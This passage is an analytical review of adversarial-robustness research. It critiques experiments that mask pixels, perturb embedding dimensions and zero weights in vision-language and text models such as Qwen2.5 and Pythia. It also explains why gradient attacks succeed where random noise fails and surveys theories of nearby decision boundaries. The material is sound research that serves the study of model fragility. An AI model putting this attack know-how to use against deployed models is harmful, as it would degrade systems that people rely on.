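| Pythia-1B | 0.1% of embedding dimensions | 29.0 | 28.8 | 25.1 | 24.5 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.1% of embedding dimensions | 76.7 | 76.0 | 62.7 | 62.3 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% of embedding dimensions | 82.3 | 81.8 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 73.7 |

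FI's large lead appears only for Qwen-VL. On the two newer vision-language models, it does about 2 points more damage than the Jacobian norm. That margin is small, given that masking the places picked by the Jacobian norm raised Qwen-VL's score on recognising celebrities from 88.2% to 90.6%. The published table also leaves out a fifth category from the preprint, comparing attributes, in which the Jacobian norm did slightly more damage than FI (43% against 46%).

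The formula doesn't explain why FI did so much better on Qwen-VL. One guess is that a numerical cut-off contributed. If the code treats very small values in G as zero, pixels with weak effects get low scores, which makes FI depend on the strength of a pixel's effect.

The table of image results probably contains a copying mistake. The 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-VL have the same unaltered scores, to three decimal places, in all four categories. On questions about what objects are for, their scores are also identical under all three measures.

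It is also unclear how much of the image the researchers masked. The preprint describes ten patches and the published version ten pixels, with the same results for Qwen-VL. In a 224-by-224 image, ten patches of 16 by 16 pixels would cover 5% of the picture, while ten pixels would cover 0.02%. If Qwen-VL lost more than a third of its correct answers because of ten masked pixels, that would show remarkable fragility, but ten patches could cause the same loss simply by hiding a face or a hand.

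The selected mask may do more harm than a random one because it hides evidence that anyone would need to answer the question. The random control doesn't rule this out. In the food-web example, the high scores clustered around the organisms, while a random mask would often land on empty background. The researchers judged that the masked diagram still showed everything needed to answer, but they report no such check for MMBench. Masking random places on the same objects would be a better comparison.

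### Altering a few embedding dimensions

For text, the preprint tested its gradient attack on the top 0.1% of embedding dimensions in four small Pythia models, with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. Most of the reported accuracies are close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the smallest model's range from 0.2% to 15.5%. The preprint doesn't report unperturbed scores, so these results are weak evidence of the attack's effect. The models may have done just as badly without it.

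The published version confirms this for the largest of the four models. Pythia-1B scored 29.0% before the attack, and on two of the four subjects it was already just below the 25% expected by chance. FI could only lower its average from slightly above chance to slightly below it. The Qwen2.5 results are far more informative. The 3B model lost 15.9 points with FI and 0.7 with randomly chosen dimensions, while the 7B model lost 8.6 and 0.5. FI again lowered scores only slightly more than the Jacobian norm did, by 1.5 points for the 3B model and 0.9 for the 7B model.

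The table's caption suggests that the attack in the random row chose dimensions at random but still used the gradient to decide which way to shift them, which is different from adding random noise. If so, the comparison isolates the effect of location and shows that a gradient attack is nearly harmless in the wrong dimensions. But the researchers matched only the number of dimensions. They give no limit on the size of the shift, and if each shift was proportional to the gradient, the randomly chosen dimensions also moved less than the targeted ones.

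The number of perturbed dimensions is uncertain too. Dai and colleagues write in the preprint that they perturbed only the first token of each prompt. A token embedding has 512 dimensions in Pythia-70M and 2,048 in Pythia-1B, so 0.1% is about half a dimension in the smaller model and two in the larger. The published version does not mention the first token, so the selection there may have covered the whole prompt, or about 205 values for a 100-token prompt in Pythia-1B.

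### Zeroing weights

A change to the weights can have the same effect as a change to the input. If the first layer multiplies an input x by a matrix W, adding D to the matrix adds Dx to the layer's output. Adding d to the input instead adds Wd, so any d with Wd = Dx changes the output for that input by the same amount. *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also links robustness to weight changes with robustness to input changes.

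Zeroing the 1% of Qwen2-7B's weights with the highest FI reduced its accuracy on MMLU geography to below 25%, while zeroing a random 5% of its weights barely affected accuracy.

According to the preprint, however, the "random" weights came only from those with lower FI. A truly random 5% would include about one in twenty of the most sensitive weights, but this control includes none of them. Since changing the top 1% can ruin the model, leaving them out could make some difference to the result.

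The formula points to a bigger problem with the control. A weight multiplies one input value of a layer and adds the result to one output value, so its effect on every answer is the effect of that output value, scaled by the input value. FI ignores scale, so when only one token position matters, all the weights that feed the same output value have the same FI. This holds exactly in the feed-forward part of the last layer, where only the final position affects the next token.

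Picking the highest scores would thus tend to remove all the inputs to some output values, switching those values off. The random control removes a few inputs from each of many values, which leaves most of the signal in place. This difference in pattern may explain part of the gap. Zeroing randomly chosen whole rows of the weight matrices would test that.

The researchers also had damaged models write answers to the open-ended requests in Alpaca-Eval. They estimated FI from the first five tokens of each response and averaged it over ten sampled responses. The table gives the length-adjusted percentage of answers preferred to those of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

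| Model | Intact | 6% zeroed, high FI | 6% zeroed, random | 10% zeroed, high FI | 10% zeroed, random | 12% zeroed, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 43 | 38 | 41 | 9 | 42 | 8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 42 | 40 | 38 | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42 | 32 | 40 | 0 | 19 | 10 |
| Qwen2 7B | 41 | 3 | 35 | 3 | 20 | 8 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 14 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

With 6% of weights zeroed, the choice of weights was decisive for Qwen2 7B but made little difference for two of the three Llama models. Llama 3 8B even did slightly better without its high-FI weights than without random ones. At 12%, random zeroing ruined every model. The contrast thus appears within a limited range of damage, and that range differs between models. (The random results for Llama 2 13B are also odd. Its score was 34 with 8% of weights zeroed and 42 with 10%, as if further damage had repaired it.)

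Random zeroing changed the wording of the answers considerably, even at 6%. ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words that equals 1 for identical texts, averaged between 0.40 and 0.59 when these answers were compared with the intact model's. Quality fell much less for most models, so much of the change may have been harmless rephrasing. If the models pick words partly at random, even two answers from an intact model to the same question would score below 1.

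The published version adds the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-13B, which withstood the zeroing of high-FI weights far better than Qwen2-7B did. With 5% of weights zeroed, its accuracy was only 1 to 5 points lower for high-FI weights than for random ones. The gap became large at 15%, where action-recognition accuracy was 25% after zeroing high-FI weights and 68% after zeroing random ones.

A gentler test gave weaker support for FI. Dai and colleagues merged a mathematics model and a medical model by combining their weights, and protected the weights with the highest FI in each. Protection raised average accuracy from 52.4% to 53.3% for plain averaging and from 58.1% to 59.5% for the best variant of TIES, another merging method. It lowered average accuracy by 0.1 points for a third method. If high-FI weights were as critical as the zeroing test suggests, protecting them might have helped more.

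Other selection methods also support the finding that a model can depend heavily on a few parts. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this on the attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B, which move information between token positions. Removing five heads selected for mathematics lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by about 41%. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6%, with a standard deviation almost as large. Replacing the selected heads' outputs with their averages, which is less disruptive than setting them to zero, still lowered the score by 36%. General ability hardly changed, so these heads seem to support a specific skill rather than being weak points of the whole model.

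Some weak points show up only when several neurons are disrupted together. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), masking four critical neurons together raised a model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by a factor of 100,000 to a million. Masking any three or fewer of them did only mild damage. A method that scores weights one at a time, as FI does here, could easily miss such a group.

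## A random direction rarely points towards the decision boundary

Choosing a good direction can help an attacker even when no pixel or embedding dimension is especially fragile. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every direction is nearly parallel to any given flat surface. If the decision boundary near an input is roughly flat, a random change moves the input mostly alongside the boundary, while a change along the gradient moves it directly towards the boundary. In d dimensions, noise has to be about √d times as long as the shortest successful attack before it often changes the answer, and √d is 388 for a 224-by-224 colour image.

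Researchers have proved versions of this result for flat and gently curved boundaries. The result matches some measurements on image classifiers almost exactly, but in others, noise did more harm than it would with a flat boundary.

### The square root of the dimension

Take a model that chooses between two answers by computing a score,

f(x) = w · x + b

A linear classifier computes the score w·x + b for an input x, where the vector w holds one weight for each of the d input values and b is a constant. It outputs A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. The decision boundary is the flat surface where the score is zero, and the gradient of the score is w at every input.

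Adding a change h moves the score by

w · h = ‖w‖ ‖h‖ cos θ

where ‖ ‖ is the L2 length and θ is the angle between the change and w. A change of length e along the gradient has cos θ = 1, so it moves the score by e‖w‖.

If we rotate the axes so that the first one points along w, then cos θ for a random change is the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and the coordinates all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The typical size of cos θ is therefore 1/√d, and a random change of length e typically moves the score by only e‖w‖/√d. Half the time, it moves the score away from the boundary.

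If the input lies at distance r from the boundary, the best attack of length e succeeds as soon as e exceeds r. A random change of the same length shifts an input with d dimensions towards or away from the boundary by about e/√d, and in high dimensions these shifts closely follow a bell curve. On a 224-by-224 image, a random change 100 times as long as r would cross the boundary about once in 19,000 tries. One 388 times as long would cross in 16% of tries, and the rate never exceeds 50%, however long the change.

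Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved the √d result for linear classifiers in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. They offered it as an explanation for why neural networks withstood random noise but failed under attacks, as Szegedy's group had observed.

A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, which gives noise more boundaries to cross. Suppose 100,000 boundaries lie equally close to an input in unrelated directions. The largest shift that noise causes towards any of them is then about √(2 ln 100,000) ≈ 4.8 times the typical shift, so the ratio for the image falls from 388 to about 81. For a single token embedding in Pythia-1B, which has 2,048 dimensions, it falls from 45 to about 9. In practice the ratio should fall less, because usually only a few tokens are plausible at each step.

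### Small changes that add up

The argument also works when the budget limits the change to each pixel. For a linear score, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed, the fast gradient sign method is then the best possible attack, because every pixel pushes the score the same way. If the limit is ε and the weights have average magnitude m, the score moves by

ε · (|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = ε m d

When the signs are chosen at random, most of the changes to the score cancel out, and the score typically moves by ε times the L2 length of w. The attack moves it further by a factor equal to the sum of the weights' magnitudes divided by their L2 length, which is about 0.8√d if the weights follow a bell curve.

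Suppose the weights on the pixel values of a 224-by-224 image have an average magnitude of 0.001, and each value can change by at most 8/255. The attack moves the score by 4.7, while noise with random signs typically moves it by 0.015. If the score is the logarithm of the odds between the two answers, the attack can overturn an answer the model gave with 99% probability. The noise leaves that probability at 99%.

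Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended the √d result to many kinds of noise and showed how the ratio between the random and targeted perturbations needed to change the label depends on the classifier's weights. If the classifier uses only one pixel, the ratio under an L-infinity limit falls to about 1, because an attacker can only change that pixel by ε, and random noise changes it by nearly as much. Knowing the gradient gives an attacker an advantage when they can use it to coordinate small changes to many pixels.

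Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to targeted perturbations because they are too close to linear. Many networks use units that return their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, so each unit is linear on either side of zero. Designers favour these units because they are easy to train. Researchers had previously suspected the opposite, that extreme non-linearity scattered small pockets of error throughout the input space.

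Their experiments supported the linear account. A linear classifier was just as vulnerable as a deep network. On images of handwritten 3s and 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when the gradient-sign attack could change each pixel by 0.25. When they moved an image steadily along the attack direction, a deep network's ten digit scores changed linearly over long stretches, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range instead of appearing in small pockets.

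They also tested a very non-linear network, whose units respond only near a stored point. It misclassified 55.4% of the attacked images, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for a deep network built from linear pieces. The linear account also helps explain why one attack can fool several models. When the deep network and a linear classifier both misread an attacked image, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. When the deep and non-linear networks were both wrong, they agreed 54.3% of the time.

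*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) concludes that its experiments falsify the basic assumption of the linear account. A piecewise-linear network divides the input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one. If the linear account were true, an image and its attacked version would lie in the same region. In the experiments they did not, and the path along the gradient-sign direction crossed significantly more regions than a path in a random direction.

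The result rules out exact linearity between an image and its attacked version, but the number of regions along a path does not measure how much the slope changes between them. If the changes are small, the network can be almost linear along a path that crosses many regions. The √d argument also doesn't require a linear network, only a boundary that is nearly flat over the distance the noise covers, which is easier to test by measuring where the boundary lies.

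### Searching a random part of the space

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, measured robustness to perturbations that are partly random and partly targeted. They picked m random directions and let the attacker use any combination of them. When m = 1, the attacker can only choose how far to go along one random line, and when m equals d, the number of input dimensions, the attack is unrestricted.

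For a flat boundary, the best change in this random subspace points along the part of the gradient that lies within it. A random m-dimensional subspace captures about m/d of the gradient's squared length, and therefore √(m/d) of its length. The shortest successful change within the subspace is then

r √(d/m)

where r is again the distance to the boundary. An attacker limited to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a change only about ten times as long as the best possible one. On a 224-by-224 image, that 1% is about 1,505 dimensions. Since the shortest attack is often invisible, one ten times as long can be hard to notice too.

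If a model's weights are spread evenly over its inputs, choosing 1% of the pixels at random has the same effect as choosing a random subspace. This helps explain why a gradient attack on a random 0.1% of embedding dimensions lowered accuracy by less than one point in Dai and colleagues' test on language models. By the formula, such an attack needs a change about 32 (√1000) times as long as the best one. Attacking the dimensions that the researchers selected did much more damage, which suggests that sensitivity was spread unevenly.

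For flat boundaries, the law is a theorem with explicit error bounds. When m is at least 250, the ratio is within about 13% of √(d/m) with high probability. With a single random direction, the ratio varies far more because some directions are almost parallel to the boundary.

Fawzi and colleagues then tested the law on four image classifiers of the time, using 1,000 images for each. They searched for the shortest successful change in a random subspace and in the full space, then divided the ratio of the first length to the second by √(d/m). A value of 1 means the prediction was exact.

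| Network and images | m/d = 1/4 | m/d = 1/36 | m/d = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

The averages ranged from 1.00 to 1.10 over all the subspace sizes tested. Individual images varied little for the two ImageNet networks, with standard deviations of at most 0.08, but more for handwritten digits, with standard deviations of up to 0.34. A hundredth of the dimensions is only about eight for the digits, so chance has a larger effect.

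This is strong evidence for the geometric explanation, but it comes from searches over many random directions at once. The smallest subspace in the table has a hundredth as many dimensions as the input, whereas a sample of pure noise moves the input in a single direction. For pure noise, the paper gives one example, a photograph of a cauliflower that VGG-F mistook for an artichoke. The random change that caused the mistake was plainly visible, but a change optimised over ten random directions was much fainter.

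The researchers also hid a message in a picture by allowing only changes made from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". These copies gave about one usable direction for every 228 dimensions, so the law predicts a change about 15 times the minimum length. The best combination of words was invisible in the picture and changed its label from "potflower" to "pineapple". An attacker who uses the gradient to combine patterns can therefore succeed even when the patterns have no particular connection to the model.

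### How flat the boundary has to be

Fawzi and colleagues proved that the same law holds for curved boundaries, up to constant factors, if the boundary does not bend too sharply. They measured bending at each point by the largest ball that touches the boundary there and fits on one side of it. The curvature of the boundary between two answers is 1/R, where R is the smallest radius of these balls anywhere on that boundary.

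The condition becomes harder to meet as m falls. A change of length r√(d/m) in a random subspace travels far sideways before it reaches the boundary. Over that distance, a surface with radius R bends away from a flat one by about

(r√(d/m))² / 2R = r² d / (2mR)

This must be small compared with r, so R must be much larger than rd/2m. When m is large, the theorem requires R to be at least about 5rd/m. For a search over 1% of the dimensions, R must therefore be at least about 500 times the distance to the boundary. For a single random direction on a 224-by-224 image, the same expression gives about 750,000 times that distance, but the theorem's constants make the actual requirement stricter.

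Fawzi and colleagues could not measure the curvature directly in so many dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices through the boundary, each containing the shortest attack and one random direction. In these slices the boundary was nearly straight except at corners where a third answer's region began, and the condition does not apply to those corners. The curvature estimated from the slices met the condition for a thousandth of the dimensions. The boundary could still bend sharply in directions that the slices missed.

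The √d law assumes that the boundary is flat. If the boundary bends towards the input, noise can reach it sooner than the law predicts, and if it bends away, noise may never reach it.

### Two balls that almost coincide

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, asked how likely it is that random testing would reveal a nearby boundary. Their first theorem concerns a single input at distance r from a flat boundary. They draw the random change evenly from a ball of radius e, where e is at least r. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so nearly every change has a length close to e. The probability of crossing the boundary is at most

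½ (1 − r²/e²)^(d/2)

For noise twice as long as the distance to the boundary, this limit is 12% in 10 dimensions and about 3 in 10 million in 100 dimensions. Testers who rely on random noise would therefore need exponentially more samples as the dimension grows.

The theorem does not cover how many inputs lie close to a boundary, or whether a classifier can be accurate when most of them do. The researchers built a model with two classes to study these questions. The inputs of each class lie inside a ball of radius 1, and a flat boundary runs midway between the two centres, at distance r from each. Although the balls overlap almost completely when r is 0.05, a classifier may still be able to tell the classes apart.

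In high dimensions, a classifier can be accurate even when its inputs lie close to the decision boundary, because most of a ball's volume lies close to any flat slice through its centre. For a point drawn at random from a ball of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, the distance from such a slice is typically 0.01. If each class fills a ball like this centred 0.05 from the boundary, its inputs lie about 0.05 from the boundary, with a typical spread of 0.01, so few are on the wrong side.

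The model's three main theorems use a number A, which limits how densely the inputs can cluster. Evenly spread inputs have A = 1. The theorems state that

- the probability of a correct answer on an unaltered input is at least 1 − ½A(1 − r²)^(d/2);
- the probability that some change of length e or less produces a wrong answer is at least 1 − ½A(1 − (e − r)²)^(d/2);
- the probability that a random change from a ball of radius e produces a wrong answer is at most A(1 − (r/(1 + e))²)^(d/2).

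Take 10,000 dimensions, evenly spread inputs, centres 0.05 from the boundary and changes of size 0.1.

| Event | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|
| The model gets an unaltered input wrong | at most 1.8 in a million |
| An input has no successful attack of size 0.1 | at most 1.8 in a million |
| A random change of size 0.1 gives a wrong answer | at most 3.2 in 100,000 |

So nearly every input has a successful attack, but at most about 3 in 100,000 random changes of the same size succeed. This upper limit is loose, as an estimate that assumes a normal distribution puts the true rate near 3 in 10 million. Most of those successes are on inputs the model already got wrong.

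Random changes in this model become harmful at about the size the √d law predicts, which for 10,000 dimensions is about 100 times the distance to the boundary. By the same estimate, a random change of size 2.5, or 50 times that distance, makes the model give a wrong answer about 3% of the time.

Two more theorems show that the gradient immediately gives an attacker the best direction, and that a change that works on one input tends to work on others in the same class. In 10,000 dimensions, if a change pushes one input at least 0.05 past the boundary, the second theorem gives at least a 91% chance that it also works on another random input from that class. Such a change is an idealised counterpart of the fixed patterns that Kim and colleagues added to every picture.

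The asymmetry depends on a gap between typical inputs and the boundary. Sutton and colleagues showed this by replacing the balls with two half-balls whose flat faces meet at the boundary. Typical inputs then lie within about 1/√d of the boundary, and random changes of length e move them about e/√d towards or away from it, so both distances shrink together as the dimension grows. A bell-curve estimate gives a crossing rate of about 3% for changes of size 0.1, whatever the dimension. Random tests would soon reveal this weakness. If the boundary were slightly further away, an attack could still reach it easily, but random changes would almost never cross it.

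The researchers extended the theorems to boundaries that aren't flat and to other data distributions. These versions give weaker limits the further the boundary is from flat.

### Noise up to ten times as long as the attack

Sutton and colleagues also compared attacks and noise on real images. They trained a small network for each of the 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10. For every image that a network classified correctly, they computed the gradient once, tried 256 lengths along it, up to an L2 length of 5, and recorded the shortest attack that changed the answer. They then applied 2,000 random changes of that length to the same image, and 2,000 more at each of two, five and ten times that length.

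They repeated the test on pictures of clothing and traffic signs, and on two ready-made classifiers for ImageNet. The table gives results for test images, in per cent. For the first three datasets, each figure is the median over several pairs of classes. In the last three columns, an attackable image is counted if at least one of the 2,000 random changes altered the classifier's answer.

| Images and network | Values per image | Attack succeeds | Noise at 2× | Noise at 5× | Noise at 10× |
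|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small networks | 3,072 | 90.0 | 0.17 | 2.6 | 40.6 |
| Fashion MNIST, small networks | 784 | 53.0 | 0.09 | 13.4 | 57.4 |
| Traffic signs, small networks | 2,700 | 77.0 | 0.36 | 5.1 | 36.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 2.5 |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.1 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 1.4 |

At the attack's own length, the median for CIFAR-10 was just 0.06%. Since a single success out of 2,000 was enough to count, the proportion of random changes that worked was lower still. Even at ten times the attack's length, only 83 of the 2,000 changes altered the answer for one picture of a cat, and 4 for one picture of an aeroplane. (Adding noise to images during training did little to protect the networks against attacks.)

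As the geometry predicts, attacks succeed where much longer random changes fail, and noise is least effective on the images with the most dimensions. But noise ten times as long as the attack changed the answer for far more images than a flat boundary would allow. For a CIFAR-10 image, the single-input theorem limits the success rate to about one in 10 million random changes. At that rate, 2,000 changes per image would alter the answer for at most one image in 5,000, but they altered it for two in five.

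Part of the difference probably comes from the attack, which followed a single gradient in a straight line and may have missed shorter routes to the boundary. If the true distance were about five-eighths of the recorded distance, even a flat boundary would produce a rate near 41% at ten times the recorded distance.

The rates for different pairs of classes suggest that the size of the noise matters, as well as its ratio to the distance from the boundary. At ten times the attack's length, the rate ranged from 5% for deer and horses to 59% for dogs and trucks. If the boundary were flat, only the ratio should affect the result. Among the nine pairs of classes that are neighbours in the dataset's numbering, noise changed the answer for 6% to 7% of images in the three pairs with the shortest average attacks, and for 41% to 45% in five of the other six. Longer attacks meant heavier noise, because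 the researchers scaled the noise to the attack. Heavy noise may make an image so unlike the training data that the network's answer changes for reasons unrelated to the nearest boundary, or the boundary may curve.

The √d law thus explains well why light noise fails, but is less reliable for predicting how much heavy noise a model can take.

### Pixel limits and effective dimensions

Sutton and colleagues warn that their rarity theorem assumes the L2 length of the noise stays fixed as the dimension grows. Many tests fix the L-infinity limit instead, so the L2 length grows with √d, which cancels the protection that the extra dimensions would provide.

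For example, changing every pixel value up or down by 8/255 at random typically shifts an image towards or away from a flat boundary by 0.031, whether the image has a thousand values or a million. This noise will practically never cross a boundary 1 unit away, and will cross one 0.05 away about 6% of the time. The gradient-sign attack's advantage over random noise grows with resolution. On a 224-by-224 image with normally distributed weights, the attack shifts the image by about 9.7.

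The relevant number of dimensions may also be smaller than the number of pixels. Franceschi and colleagues proved a version of the formula for Gaussian noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. If the noise is spread evenly over k directions and the gradient lies entirely within them, the ratio is about √k instead of √d. Suppose a classifier for 224-by-224 images relies on 100 broad patterns of light and shade. To change the classifier's answer, noise made only from those patterns would need to be about 10 times as long as the best attack, compared with 388 times for noise spread over every pixel.

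Independent noise on every pixel spreads over all d dimensions, even though photographs vary mainly along a small number of patterns because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. For a flat boundary, the ratio for this noise therefore remains √d. The ratio shrinks when the noise has the same structure as the data and the model's gradient lies along the same patterns. For language models, a random vector that matches the statistics of real internal vectors may therefore be considerably more harmful than one of equal length with no preferred direction.

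A low effective dimension weakens the two-ball theorems more directly. Those theorems assume that the inputs fill a ball fairly evenly, and A is the allowance for clustering. If the inputs occupied only a millionth of the ball's volume, A would be at least a million, and the limit of 3 in 100,000 from the worked example would become meaningless. In 10,000 dimensions, shrinking a ball's radius by 0.14% reduces its volume to a millionth. Real photographs fill far less than a millionth of any ball that contains them.

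This restriction is easy to see in the preprint of the same paper, where Sutton and colleagues (2023) used A to the power d in place of A. In the worked example, their limit on random failures would shrink as the dimension grows only if A were below about 1.001. The single-input theorem avoids this restriction because it makes no assumption about the data. It is also the most closely related to the practical question of whether noise will expose a weakness near a given image.

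High dimension explains why random changes miss a nearby boundary, but none of these results explains why the boundary is so close to almost every input. The √d law fixes only the ratio between the distance to the boundary in a random direction and the shortest distance to it. The same ratio could hold if every boundary lay 50 units from the nearest image, yet no attack within 8/255 could then succeed on a 224-by-224 picture, because the perturbation's length is at most 12.2. Goodfellow and colleagues came closer to an explanation when they showed that an attack's effect on the score can grow in proportion to the number of pixels. But that growth requires the average weight to stay the same as images get larger. If the weights shrink in proportion, the effect stays constant, and only the attack's advantage over noise continues to grow.

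## Why a wrong answer lies so close to almost every input

There are at least four explanations for the short distance between most inputs and the decision boundary:

- Networks confidently assign a vast range of meaningless images to every concept, so some of them lie near any picture.
- Photographs contain faint patterns that predict the right label, and a small change can reverse them.
- Training bends the decision boundary closely around the photographs.
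- Networks base their answers on a small part of the difference between classes.

Of the four papers that introduced these explanations, only the one about confidently classified images tests a vision-language model, CLIP. The other three use image classifiers and small artificial problems. None of the four tests a model that generates text.

### Perceptual manifolds and their dimensions

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's *perceptual manifold* for a concept as the set of all inputs that the network confidently assigns to that concept. For a classifier with D input values between 0 and 1, the perceptual manifold of class c is

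{x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9}

The cat manifold includes every image that the network labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence, whether or not a person would see a cat in it.

To sample the manifold, the researchers start from an image of pure noise and run a gradient attack towards "cat", with no limit on the size of the perturbation, until the confidence passes 90%.

They then use the *participation ratio* to estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy. The samples' covariance matrix has D eigenvalues, written λ, and each one is the variance along one of D perpendicular directions. The ratio is

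PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

It equals D if the samples vary equally in every direction, and 20 if they vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the rest.

| Network | Input values | PR of perceptual manifolds | PR of natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, 32-by-32 images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
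| CLIP, 224-by-224 images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

The CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 94.8% of clean images but none of the attacked ones. For CLIP, the manifold consists of images whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with the vector of a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom". The manifold for a caption of random letters had about as many dimensions as the manifolds for meaningful captions. All the images sampled from the CLIP manifolds looked like noise to a person.

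The high ratios may partly reflect the noise from which the sampling starts. A million images of pure noise, the number of samples in this study, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10's resolution and about 131,000 at ImageNet's. The two ordinary classifiers have almost the same values. If a slight change to a noise image is enough to produce a confident answer, the samples will still be spread out like noise, and their ratio will be high. In that case, the high dimension is a result of the short distance and cannot explain it. (CLIP's ratio of 2,650 on small images is well below that of pure noise, so the sampling changed those images more substantially.)

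An earlier method that does not depend on the spread of the samples also found that the manifolds have very high dimension. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) started from a training image of a different class and searched for the target class within a random m-dimensional slice of the D-dimensional image space. A random slice generally meets a flat d-dimensional surface only if m + d is at least D. If m is the smallest slice dimension at which the search reliably reaches 50% confidence, the manifold's dimension is therefore estimated as D − m. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the estimate exceeded 3,000 for every class, so slices with fewer than 72 dimensions were enough. However, the search could go any distance, so this result does not show that the manifolds are close to the starting images.

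### Linking dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues use a simple model to show why a set with more dimensions should be closer to a random image. They replace the perceptual manifold with a filled d-dimensional ellipsoid, centred at a random point of the D-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

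where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The first term covers the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. Two random points differ by a mean square of 1/6 along each of these directions, and moving within the ellipsoid cannot reduce that difference. The second term is the remaining distance if the image lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge in the other directions.

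With 3,072 input values, the first term is about 509 for a 20-dimensional ellipsoid and 2 for a 3,060-dimensional one. In the researchers' simulation, with semi-axes between 6 and 30, the total squared distance fell from about 500 at low dimensions to about 50 at full dimension. (The formula gives only 11 at full dimension because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.)

Distance depends on width as well as dimension, through the second term. A ball of radius 0.01 has all 3,072 dimensions, but its squared distance from a random image is still about 512. The paper acknowledges that dimension alone cannot determine distance, and it uses semi-axes chosen to match the estimated volume of a real network's manifold.

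Even the full-dimensional ellipsoid is too far away to explain invisible attacks. It lies at a distance of about 7 (a squared distance of 50), while changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image by at most 1.7. The ellipsoid model reproduces the trend, but the distances to real manifolds must be measured.

### Why noise is not usually a confident cat

The cat manifold can extend in almost every dimension without containing most noise images. In high dimensions, shrinking a region even slightly removes nearly all of its volume, so a set can extend in every dimension and still occupy almost none of the space. A network can give only one class more than 90% confidence, so the ten CIFAR-10 manifolds cannot overlap and therefore cannot each fill the space.

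The measured distances suggest that noise lies just outside the manifolds. Salvatore and colleagues recorded how far each noise image moved before the network became confident. The squared distance approached zero for the networks with the highest-dimensional manifolds, compared with 512 between two random images. So almost any noise image is close to an image that the network confidently labels "cat", but it has to move in the right direction to get there. By the √d law, a random step rarely goes in that direction.

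In CLIP, white noise has a similarity of about 0.25 with a vague caption such as "an image of a cat", far below the 0.6 needed to enter the cat manifold. A real photograph of a cat typically scores only about 0.3, so it falls outside the manifold too. Images in the manifold match the caption about twice as well as real photographs do, which makes the manifold a strange definition of what CLIP classifies as a cat.

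The strict threshold does not weaken the claim about closeness. Every image that scores 0.6 also passes a threshold of 0.3, so lowering the threshold cannot move the set farther from other images. The strict threshold does make the comparison of dimensions harder to interpret, because it excludes the photographs from the set they are compared with.

### Eighteen networks of differing robustness

If high-dimensional manifolds cause fragility, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional manifolds that lie further from other images. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks. They took each network's robust accuracy, the share of images it still classifies correctly under attack, from RobustBench. This public leaderboard runs a standard set of strong attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

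Both predictions held. The participation ratio, averaged over the ten classes, fell from about 3,060 for the standard network to about 250 for the most robust ones, and the squared distance from noise to the manifold rose from near zero to about 600. Distances from photographs to the "truck" manifold were slightly shorter than distances from noise, but the order of the networks was much the same.

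Samples from the most compact manifolds began to look like the right objects. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the manifolds for deer, dog and horse had ratios of 80, 133 and 140, and samples from them were recognisable. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 and the samples still looked like noise.

This correlation does not establish that dimension causes fragility. The most robust networks became robust through training on attacked images, which could both move the boundary farther from the inputs and reduce the manifold's dimension. None of the networks was trained specifically to lower the dimension. If someone lowered it by another method and robustness improved, that would be much stronger evidence.

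The confidence threshold also complicates the comparison. Standard networks often give correctly classified test images at least 95% confidence, while robust networks typically give them only 60% to 70%. A threshold of 90% therefore excludes many ordinary photographs from a robust network's manifold. Sampling has to change the image more to reach that confidence, which could explain some of the extra distance.

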